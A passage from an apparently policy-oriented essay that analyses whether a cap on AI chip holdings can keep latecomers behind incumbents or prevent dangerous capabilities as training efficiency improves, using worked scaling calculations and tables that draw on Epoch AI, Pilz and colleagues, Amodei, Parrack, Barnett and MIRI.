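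Cutting errors to a tenth would also take more than 13 years at a g of 3, because with an exponent of 0.155, it requires about 2.8 million times as much effective compute.

### When a lower level is good enough

A latecomer may not need to match the leader. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess, where engines keep getting stronger with more compute but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. A bigger machine doesn't help someone who only wants to beat humans, though it still helps against an opponent who also has an engine.

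The same may be true of ordinary office work. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, which measures how businesses use AI. Kanitkar said that in the workflows Larridin tracks, Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones, but that American models keep an advantage on the most complex tasks. The figure comes from one company's customers, and "reasonably well" is a loose standard, but the estimate shows why many buyers might not care about a lag of a year or two.

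Governments considering a cap would care more about military and security uses, where results often depend on who is ahead. If a latecomer's model finds software flaws as well as last year's best model, it is useful for checking the latecomer's own code. It is less useful against an attacker with this year's best model, who may find flaws it missed. *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?* (Hampton, 2025) makes a similar distinction about export controls, whose success depends on whether they aim to keep China behind or to keep it from certain capabilities altogether.

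### Does scarcity make small holders more efficient?

Latecomers could also close the gap by improving faster than incumbents. If the latecomer's yearly efficiency factor is g_L and the incumbent's is g_I, their effective compute becomes equal after

ln R / ln(g_L / g_I)

years. At 6 and 3, a tenfold disadvantage in chips disappears in 3.3 years. This would be real parity, even if capability rises with the logarithm of compute.

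Many analysts think that a shortage of chips has pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, while developers with plenty of chips can solve a problem by using more of them. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers found efficient forms of attention "because they had less compute to work with", whereas American developers at first used more compute on an inefficient technique. Hampton calls the Chinese approach "work smart, not hard". His example is the Chinese start-up 01.AI, whose founder put the cost of training its Yi-Lightning model at $3 million, against an estimated $80 million to $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. But GPT-4 dates from March 2023, well over a year before Yi-Lightning, and methods improved everywhere in that time.

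Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View, who spent a week visiting 14 Chinese AI and robotics developers, make the boldest estimate. In Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026), a Chinese translation of their account, they compare the companies to Toyota, which learned to build cars cheaply when steel and capital were scarce in Japan. They estimate that Chinese developers had about as much training compute at the end of 2025 as American developers had in mid-2023, yet their models were only months behind American ones. They infer that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as standard scaling laws predict.

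An advantage of that size would make up for most of a tenfold disadvantage in chips. But Azhar and Petrovic did not measure efficiency directly. They attribute to it whatever the difference in compute doesn't explain, so anything else that helped Chinese developers inflates the estimate. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones, which China's foreign ministry called groundless. American developers have also improved on the standard scaling laws, so beating those laws by a factor of four to seven doesn't imply an equal lead over OpenAI or Anthropic.

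Research papers offer some independent support. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that, after the export controls of October 2022, Chinese research shifted towards compute efficiency relative to American research. The timing fits the scarcity argument but doesn't prove it. Most of the topics that grew, such as compressing models and running them on small devices, concern the use of models after training. Progress in this area frees chips for training but does little to raise A.

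Chinese developers had other reasons to economise. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that start-ups were short of money as well as chips, and Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, describes brutal competition in their home market. A chip cap would not reproduce either condition in other countries. Critics of export controls also cite some adaptations that were not about efficiency. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) lists stockpiling chips and renting them through the cloud alongside faster innovation. A strict cap on holdings would count the stockpiles.

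A shortage of compute also holds developers back. People at every company that Azhar and Petrovic visited said they lacked compute, which meant fewer experiments and smaller models. After the US tightened its controls in November 2026, Tencent announced that its next model would be late and development would slow, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Tang Jie of the Chinese developer Zhipu has proposed judging models by the intelligence they gain per unit of resources, but at the same event he said that the gap with American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

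The scarcity argument is also weaker under a cap than under export controls, because a cap would stop the incumbent from buying chips too. The incumbent, used to adding chips every year, would soon find its 100,000 scarce, and better methods would be its only way to keep improving. It would then have much the same reason as the latecomer to use chips efficiently, and ten times as many chips for testing ideas.

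## The view that efficiency helps the largest holders most

Better training methods also work on the largest holders' chips, so some analysts conclude that efficiency leaves those holders at least as far ahead as before. On this view, older capabilities spread to almost everyone, while the newest ones stay for a time with whoever has the most computing power.

### The access effect and the performance effect

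Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) make this argument most clearly in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They separate two consequences of falling training costs. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of capability. For example, training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that each actor gets more capability from the compute it already has. The same improvement produces both effects, so a method that helps small developers reach a given capability also helps large developers exceed their current one.

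The longer 2023 version of the paper puts this into a formula. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h turns money into FLOP and f_a turns FLOP into performance. Better hardware improves f_h and better methods improve f_a. Under a cap counted in H100-equivalents, a developer at its limit can progress only through f_a.

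Pilz and colleagues then imagine three kinds of developer: large investors who build the most advanced models, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little money. A "Capability X" appears once a model passes some level of performance. The large investors reach that level first, and the others follow as training gets cheaper.

The two chip stocks used so far show how this would work under a cap. In 90 days, the incumbent's 100,000 chips do about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the latecomer's 10,000 do about 3 × 10^25. Suppose X needs 6 × 10^26 FLOP of effective compute and a more advanced capability, Y, needs 3 × 10^27. If both developers use the same methods, and those methods become three times as efficient each year, they reach X and Y after the following times.

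| Developer | Capability X | Capability Y |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent, 100,000 chips | 8 months | 25 months |
| Latecomer, 10,000 chips | 33 months | 50 months |

When the latecomer reaches X, the incumbent has already had Y for more than seven months. The incumbent has 10 times the latecomer's effective compute throughout. The 25 months between the two rows are the catch-up time from the previous section, which shrinks to 15 months if methods improve sixfold a year. Faster progress therefore leaves the incumbent in first place but shortens the period in which it alone has a new capability. Pilz and colleagues consider this period critical for governments, which could use it to prepare defences before a dangerous capability spreads.

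### What the model assumes

For simplicity, the model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that developers have only the AI models they train themselves.

Pilz and colleagues point out that constant spending is unrealistic in an open market. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. But a cap with grandfathering would hold computing power roughly constant, so the simple model fits a capped world better than the open market it was meant to describe.

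Equal access to better methods is more doubtful. In 2019 OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and training methods, but it disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If the incumbent finds a threefold gain and keeps it secret, its 90-day run rises to an effective 9 × 10^26 FLOP while the latecomer's stays at 3 × 10^25, a ratio of 30 to 1. If shared methods otherwise improve threefold a year, the secret adds one year to the catch-up time, which becomes 37 months. Once the latecomer learns the method, the ratio falls back to 10 to 1. A threefold gain known only to the latecomer would cut the ratio to 3.3 to 1. Some methods also help large training runs more than small ones, which would favour the incumbent even if everyone knew them.

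The third assumption fails whenever a leading developer publishes a model's parameters or someone steals them. The latecomer then has the capability immediately, though it still needs chips to run the model.

Even where all three assumptions hold, the incumbent's lead is worth much more in some tasks than in others. Pilz and colleagues contrast reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, with share trading and lawsuits, where the owner of a slightly better model may take most of the winnings. They drew their curves to illustrate the idea and did not fit them to data. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Pilz concede that the future course of competition between developers is "far from clear".

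### Reinvesting the savings

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, argued that cheaper training would not reduce demand for chips. Many investors had expected that it would after DeepSeek released R1 the week before. In his hypothetical example, a model that can do 40% of important coding tasks costs $10 million to train, and one that can do 60% costs $100 million. A method that doubles efficiency halves both costs. A company with $100 million could then train the 60% model for $50 million and save the rest, but Amodei expects it to spend the whole sum on a better model because a more capable system is worth so much more.

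Amodei also thought V3 was roughly on trend. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, and he placed V3 a factor of two behind the best American models. On those figures, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models developed a year earlier. He put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's $5.6 million looks far less extraordinary next to that than next to "billions". Outsiders can't check the Sonnet figure, and Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, since Anthropic competes with the Chinese company and he was arguing for strict export controls.

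His prediction about spending has held up well. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, the year after V3 came out, and that OpenAI's own was growing about fourfold a year. His prediction about reasoning models did worse. He thought that several companies could make good ones only because reinforcement learning was new and still cheap, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as the leaders spent more. But in June 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* put the best models with published parameters only four months behind the best closed ones, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025.

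Savings don't always lead to more spending. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the Jevons paradox to defend the idea that they do. The paradox is an old observation that people sometimes use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently. In an economic analysis from early 2025, Epoch AI agrees that spending on AI compute will probably rise but rejects the analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that extra use cancels only part of the saving. Drivers with more efficient cars, for example, mostly spend less on fuel.

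For Epoch AI the deciding factor is the elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how readily buyers switch between AI and other goods when their relative prices change. In the standard model with a constant σ, a gain that makes AI m times cheaper changes spending as follows:

new ratio of AI spending to other spending = old ratio × m^(σ − 1)

If AI becomes half as expensive, the ratio rises by 41% when σ is 1.5, stays the same when σ is 1, and falls by 29% when σ is 0.5.

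Computers' share of American economic output rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000 as they got cheaper, then declined once most buyers had what they needed. Spending on AI compute has so far behaved like spending on computers before 2000. It grew more than a thousandfold in the deep learning era, while the compute needed for a given result in the main training run fell about threefold a year. This shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but it doesn't prove that efficiency caused the growth, since investors might have put large sums into AI anyway. Epoch AI expects the growth to continue if AI systems learn to replace a large part of human labour. If they had stalled at the level of the chatbots of early 2025, cheaper training would eventually have meant fewer chips.

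Epoch AI also distinguishes between kinds of efficiency. Latent attention and DeepSeek's way of balancing experts should still help in very large runs, so they give the leaders a reason to train bigger models. Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) mostly produces an access effect.

### Reinvestment without new chips

Amodei wrote that only a company's financial resources limit how much of its savings it can reinvest. Under a cap, the number of chips would also be a limit. The incumbent could still run the better method on all 100,000 chips and get a stronger model for the same computing power, as in his example, but it could not then do a run on 200,000 chips. Reinvestment would therefore keep the ratio at 10 to 1, whereas in an open market it has helped the leaders increase theirs.

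A cap would also break part of a cycle that many American analysts count on. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects the country with the most computing power to train the best systems, deploy them widely and run the experiments that lead to further breakthroughs, with each advantage reinforcing the others. An incumbent under a cap could spend the revenue from its models on researchers or data, but not on more chips.

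Demand for chips would persist, however. If better methods make each chip more useful and nobody may add more, buyers will probably bid up the rental price of the legal ones. The incumbent would gain most from this, because it owns ten times as many. It could rent some of them to latecomers if the treaty allowed that, or keep them all and earn less.

It could also move chips from one use to another. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an invented example of a company's compute report, with 64% going to research on capabilities and 19% to serving customers. A company that mostly serves customers has many chips it could move to research. Moving 30,000 of its 100,000 chips would add three times the latecomer's entire stock to its research. A cap on holdings would not prevent this. Larsen and Dean would have auditors verify how companies divide their compute,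 and would limit the share that goes to improving capabilities.

### More chips, faster research

So far the incumbent has kept its lead without extending it. To extend it under a cap, the incumbent would need better methods than the latecomer has, and a large stock of chips helps it find them.

Parrack (2026) makes this argument in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, a research non-profit. Parrack asks whether the United States could deliberately run its most advanced AI research below full speed, for safety, without losing to China. Parrack thinks it could, because America's main advantage is its stock of computing power, which Parrack estimates at about nine times China's, rather than a research lead of a few months.

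More computing power speeds up research by letting a company run more experiments at once and more AI systems that do research themselves. The speedup is less than proportional because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company with about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart may do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models are equally capable. The American company could slow to its counterpart's pace by using two-sevenths of its compute for research, leaving the rest for safety, security and customers.

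Parrack's two numbers imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, since the square root of 3.5 is 1.87. By the same rule, an incumbent with ten times a latecomer's chips would do research about 3.2 times as fast. The importance of this advantage depends on how widely the incumbent's discoveries spread.

If every discovery reached the latecomer at once, the ratio in effective compute would stay at 10 to 1. If neither developer learned anything from the other, the ratio would grow. Under the square-root rule, the latecomer needs 3.2 years to make the progress the incumbent makes in one, so if the incumbent's methods improve threefold a year, the latecomer's improve only about 1.4-fold. The ratio then reaches about 21 to 1 after a year and 45 to 1 after two. The latecomer needs more than six years to reach the incumbent's starting level, compared with 25 months if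 discoveries are shared immediately. Both cases are unrealistic, and the square-root rule is a rough extrapolation from one estimate, but they show that secrecy could matter more than the size of the original chip stock.

The growing use of AI in research strengthens this argument. Pilz and colleagues suggested in a 2023 footnote that large investors might run more and better automated researchers, which would improve their methods further. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that companies with more compute can run more of the best AI systems on their own research. This could widen the gap in capabilities even if the gap in compute stays fixed, so the argument applies directly to a cap. Amodei had earlier suggested that a country's temporary lead might become durable once AI systems help to build their successors.

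*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), addresses the claim that scarcity makes small holders inventive. It accepts that the controls pushed some Chinese companies towards efficiency. But it argues that if having less compute were an advantage overall, companies would be selling their chips, and a growing share of new algorithms would come from universities, which have very few. Neither is happening. This shows that more chips are better than fewer, but it leaves open whether ten times as many produce anything close to ten times the progress, and on Parrack's figures they don't.

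Parrack considers three ways in which the case for relying on compute could fail. In one, China pools its computing power while American companies remain rivals. Under a cap, ten latecomers with 10,000 chips each could likewise match the incumbent by working together, unless the treaty counted a joint project as a single holder. In another, export controls fail while the US is slowing down. The equivalent under a cap would be a latecomer that hides chips. If it had 20,000 undeclared chips in addition to its declared 10,000, the incumbent's advantage in research speed would fall from about 3.2 times to 1.8 times.

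The remaining objection, that the US might accidentally lose its lead to China, is harder to quantify. The estimate of 1.9 assumes equally capable models, and a large number of AI researchers may do little to make up for a rival's clearly better ones. Parrack also worries that another country could gain much of the American research lead through theft, by stealing a model's parameters or copying secret methods. A thief can't copy the chips, though, which is probably the best reason to regard a large stock of them as a safer advantage than a better algorithm.

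### Running the models

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that even American companies had used only a fraction of their compute to train their best models. A latecomer that trains an equally good model may therefore still be far behind in how much it can use that model. A company with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many copies, or let each copy work longer on a problem.

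Parrack thinks of these copies as workers. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the US could still deploy about nine times as many copies in its economy and armed forces. The ratio could be higher. If the latecomer in the running example puts 5,000 chips into research and 5,000 into deployment, the incumbent can match its research compute and still have 95,000 chips for deployment, 19 times as many as the latecomer. Parrack does a similar calculation for the two countries and gets a ratio of about 17.

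Numbers like these would matter a great deal in computer security. Parrack imagines several AI defenders for every AI attacker. Pilz and colleagues likewise expect that large holders can defend themselves by running more copies, even after smaller holders' models have caught up in quality. They caution that this won't work everywhere. A weaker model might help someone design a poison for which even a much better model can't find a cure, however many copies are running.

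But inference is also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of this comes from better hardware, which a capped holder might not be allowed to add, but even a much smaller improvement would let 10,000 chips serve many more people. The incumbent's chips would improve by the same factor, so whether the latecomer gains on the incumbent depends on how much inference each needs.

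If the two developers serve equally large home markets, and each market at first takes 8,000 chips to serve, each developer can use its remaining chips for training and research.

| Chips needed to serve each market | Left for the incumbent | Left for the latecomer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 92,000 | 2,000 | 46 to 1 |
| 4,000 | 96,000 | 6,000 | 16 to 1 |
| 800 | 99,200 | 9,200 | 10.8 to 1 |

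Here the latecomer benefits far more than the incumbent when inference needs fewer chips. Halving the number needed triples the chips the latecomer has for research, while the incumbent gains about 4%. But however efficient inference becomes, the incumbent still has at least 10 times as many research chips as the latecomer.

Rising demand could cancel much of this gain. *The Epoch Brief* reported in June 2026 that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, one Chinese developer complained that daily demand "already takes up the vast majority of our compute" and left little for long-term research. With customers waiting, any chips that a better method frees will soon be used to serve them. The latecomer could keep those chips for research by turning customers away, but it would lose revenue that helps pay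 its researchers.

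## The view that efficiency defeats the cap itself

Whether the incumbent stays ten times ahead matters little to governments that want a cap because they consider certain AI systems too dangerous to build. A fixed cap limits the number of chips, but the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling, so a legal stock of chips eventually becomes large enough to train those systems.

Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) raised an early form of this objection against rules that single out AI models by their training compute. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described it as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Even people who want to halt AI development accept much of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button", concedes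 that better architectures and training techniques would soon make any fixed threshold outdated.

### Incumbents and small holders

The objection combines two claims. The first is that a cap fails to hold back incumbents, because they get more capability every year from the chips they already have. In the earlier example, the incumbent with 100,000 chips reached Capability Y after 25 months without buying any more, even though Y at first took ten times the compute of its 90-day run. The second is that a cap fails to keep a dangerous capability from small holders, because the number of chips needed to train it falls to a few hundred and eventually to a few dozen.

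*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates how much capability rises for a fixed amount of training compute, which is relevant to incumbents. It also estimates how much less compute is needed over time to reach a fixed capability, which is relevant to small holders.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, distinguishes two similar problems for a treaty that limits the size of training runs. In data centres that inspectors monitor, better methods may make it possible to train a dangerous model within the limit, and the treaty's members would then have to lower the limit. The same model may also eventually become trainable on clusters too small for inspectors to monitor, which lowering the limit would not prevent. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller stocks of chips or, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests, a large share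 of the world's chips from the start. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### How long a fixed cap lasts

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and the cap allows runs of up to 10^24 FLOP. At the working speed used so far, a 90-day run takes about 32,000 H100-class chips for 10^26 FLOP and about 320 for 10^24.

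If efficiency multiplies effective compute by g each year, the capability fits under the cap after

cap lifetime = ln(compute needed today / compute the cap allows) / ln g

years. Here the compute has to fall by a factor of 100. At a g of 3, that takes ln 100 / ln 3, or about 4.2 years. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60, and the table also shows a looser and a stricter cap.

| Yearly efficiency factor g | Cap allows 10^25 FLOP | Cap allows 10^24 FLOP | Cap allows 10^23 FLOP |
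|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

For a given rate of efficiency growth, each tenfold tightening of the cap adds the same delay, however strict the cap already is. Lowering the cap from 3,200 chips to 320 adds 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), but only ten months if it grows sixteenfold each year (g = 16).

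A holder of 320 chips could also train for longer. At a g of 3, a 90-day run can start after 4.2 years and finish after 4.4. A year-long run supplies four times as much compute, so it can start after 2.9 years and finish after 3.9. The holder still makes up most of the compute shortfall by waiting for better methods, and the longer run saves only about half a year.

Grandfathering lets the incumbent keep its 100,000 chips, which can do 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, so it could train this model in the first month of the treaty. The cap lifetime in the table applies only to holders who must obey the lower limit.

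The same formula applies to chips that nobody monitors. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the threshold for monitoring a cluster at 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, 16 H100s running at peak speed would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. At a more realistic 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, they would need about five years. At that speed, they would do about 5 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days. The compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall to that level after 6.9 years at a g of 3, or 2.7 years at a g of 16.

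### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that g is constant, which recent data give some reason to doubt. OpenAI has published the prediction error of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Both larger training runs and better methods lower this error, so the figure is not an estimate of g. But a drafter who assumed in 2025 that progress would continue at the same rate might already have set the cap too high. Progress could also slow, since a cap would take chips away from research.

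It also treats a gain as equally large at every scale, though many methods give larger gains in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. Gains that appear only in the largest runs don't help a small run reach a given capability. If methods improve threefold a year for large runs but only twofold for runs of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the example lasts 6.6 years instead of 4.2.

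Small holders would also need the data behind the gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of model designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The designs and collections were public. If the best new data stay inside a few companies, a latecomer that depends on public data would gain efficiency more slowly than this.

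The cap could also fail sooner for two other reasons. Training may take less compute today than the drafters think, because nobody knows how much a given dangerous capability requires until someone trains a model that has it. The calculation also assumes that each holder trains its own model, but a small holder could use a leaked one. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on just a few, and that the parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte.

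### Epoch AI's three issues

The argument so far assumes that effective training compute determines capability. In *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* (2025), Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter argue that this link is weakening. They wrote about rules such as the EU's threshold for training runs, and their points apply differently to a cap on chip holdings.

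Their first issue is that some training compute raises capability far more than the rest. OpenAI's o1, at its highest setting, scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o 50%. Epoch AI guesses that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining (the main run, in which a model learns to predict text), and that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made little difference. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, but a later comparison supports the same point. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

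This weakens a holdings cap as much as a limit on runs, because a developer with a small stock can do reasoning training too. A limit on runs can at least set a separate threshold for each stage. MIRI's draft, for example, would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23. A holdings cap applies to all chips, whatever the developer uses them for. However, reasoning training's low compute needs were partly temporary. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, a stage that starts at a tenth of pretraining compute overtakes it within half a year, and scaling it further then takes a great many chips.

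The second issue is that the usual count leaves out some compute. In distillation, it covers the student's training but not the teacher's. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Developers also use models to score answers during reinforcement learning and to write training data, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

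A limit on single runs has to define which of these operations count, and developers will look for the ones that don't. A holdings cap avoids most of this problem, because if a company trains the teacher, the student and the scoring model itself, all three have to share the same chips. The exception is a teacher that belongs to another company. The phi-4 data came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so phi-4 benefited from a far larger training run than its own. Under a cap with grandfathering, a latecomer could train on data from the incumbent's model in the same way, if the incumbent sells access to it.

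Third, a model's abilities in use also depend on the software around it and how long it reasons. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, gives a model access to tools and databases, which makes it much better at programming without more training. Neither a cap on chip holdings nor a limit on training runs restricts such software. Longer reasoning on each question needs chips, so a cap on holdings restricts it, but a limit on training runs does not.

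Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models that take the most compute, and it does not conclude that compute limits are useless. It recommends using compute to find models that deserve scrutiny. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that the cruder a measure of risk is, the less burdensome and less final the requirements attached to it should be. That counts against relying on a chip cap alone, because a cap is a flat prohibition based on a crude measure. Reporting a harmless model takes developers a little time, whereas a cap could stop them from training it. A cap that is too loose would also leave a dangerous model legal.

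### Chatham House on single points of control

Chatham House, the London policy institute, goes further in criticising US export controls and asserts that "any single point of control will be circumvented." It gives three reasons not to regard chips as a permanent chokepoint. Strong demand makes smuggling profitable, and grey markets allegedly exist in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Developers can improve their models through better algorithms, designs and inference instead of more chips. Countries also compete over how quickly businesses adopt AI, for which a smaller model may be good enough.

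These reasons only partly apply to a chip cap. Smuggling would be harder if every state had to account for its chips, though enforcing a treaty would still require finding hidden chips. The adoption argument is about who profits from AI, but a cap meant to prevent dangerous systems could succeed even if cheap models spread everywhere. The efficiency argument applies fully, but it doesn't show that a cap can be circumvented quickly, since DeepSeek, the main example, still depended on a stock of good chips.

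Chatham House also wants governments to keep regulating compute. It proposes combining thresholds for training compute with checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud and restrictions on what people may run on them, because all three together are harder to get around than one.

### The defence of a cap that only delays

Defenders of caps mostly accept the arithmetic. A cap prevents a capability if nobody can train a model that has it while the cap is in force, and delays it if somebody eventually can. If efficiency keeps improving by a constant factor g above 1, a fixed cap can only delay a capability, because the compute needed to train it will eventually fall below the cap. The cap could prevent a capability only if progress stopped, or if even the best possible method needed more compute than the cap allows. Nobody knows the minimum compute needed for any capability that worries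 governments.

Their first reply is that even a temporary delay is valuable, because governments and researchers can use the time. Larsen and Dean estimate that their limit on research compute would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration once AI systems improve AI themselves, by about a year. They think that is most likely not enough, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable regime. The time available depends on who takes part. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the research group to which both belong, estimates that the United States could slow down alone for at most about a year before China caught up, while an international agreement could allow a slowdown of years and potentially decades.

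A delay may also create problems later. *cruxes for overhang*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that scarce compute pushes developers towards efficient methods they would otherwise have neglected. If those methods also work at large scale, capabilities could jump when the restriction ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept that a limit on how well models may predict text carries a similar danger, since companies would keep finding methods that the limit stops them from fully using. They argue that this build-up does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained first. They add that the limit might last, or that governments might lift it gradually.

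A holdings cap should cause less of this build-up than a limit on models. Developers can apply each new method as soon as they find it, and there are no idle chips that could be put to use if the treaty collapsed. Unmet demand for chips does build up, but manufacturers would need time to satisfy it.

Another reply is that a cap still limits how many copies of a model a holder can run after training it. If one copy needs a server with eight chips, a holder of 320 chips can run 40 copies and the incumbent can run 12,500. This limit helps against dangers that require large-scale work, such as attacking thousands of computer networks at once or automating AI research. Barnett makes the related point that if a reasoning model becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of compute on each problem, only large clusters can run it that way, and inspectors may already be monitoring those clusters.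 The limit on copies helps much less if a single copy can do the damage, and more efficient inference raises the number of copies that 320 chips can run.

The defenders' remaining argument concerns capabilities that no model has yet. A capability that would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods would fit under a cap of 10^24 FLOP only after 8.4 years at a g of 3, or 3.3 years at a g of 16. In the GPT-4 period, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* could point out that the most advanced language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If that pattern continues, a fixed cap will stop restricting today's capabilities long before it stops restricting the more dangerous ones.

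But the next dangerous step may not need a larger training run. Larsen, Lifland and Westover find it plausible that further training alone could turn existing base models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite a limit on pretraining. Given this uncertainty, MIRI proposes a limit of 10^24 FLOP, well below the compute used to train today's leading models, partly because it expects the compute needed for a given capability to fall considerably before any agreement takes effect. It admits that even this limit would be a gamble. Its draft also restricts research on better methods, because such research would otherwise keep making the limit less effective after the agreement took effect.

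Grandfathering weakens the argument from future capabilities most for incumbents. At a g of 3, the incumbent's 100,000 chips could train the 10^28 capability in a 90-day run after about 3.2 years, more than five years before a holder of 320 chips could. A government that fears the spread of such a system could use the years between the two to prepare, but a government that wants nobody to build it would have only about three years before the incumbent could.

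## How fast compute requirements fall, and for whom

The earlier tables used yearly efficiency factors from 3 to 60, so a latecomer with a tenth of the incumbent's chips might need from 7 to 25 months to reach the incumbent's starting level. Better data would narrow this range somewhat, but much of it comes from researchers measuring different things.

They all try to estimate the efficiency factor A, which researchers also call a compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows it as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against training compute. A single factor describes the shift properly only if the curve moves equally far at every point.

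### Rates estimated from past models

The usual figure of about threefold a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that methods improved 2.83-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold in total. But developers adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, so a statistical fit can't easily separate their effects. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this may reduce the total about tenfold, which would make the yearly factor a little over 2.

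*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a higher estimate, about 6, and covers more than pretraining. It combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models and assumes that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the capability gained as compute grows and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each family in the same way at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

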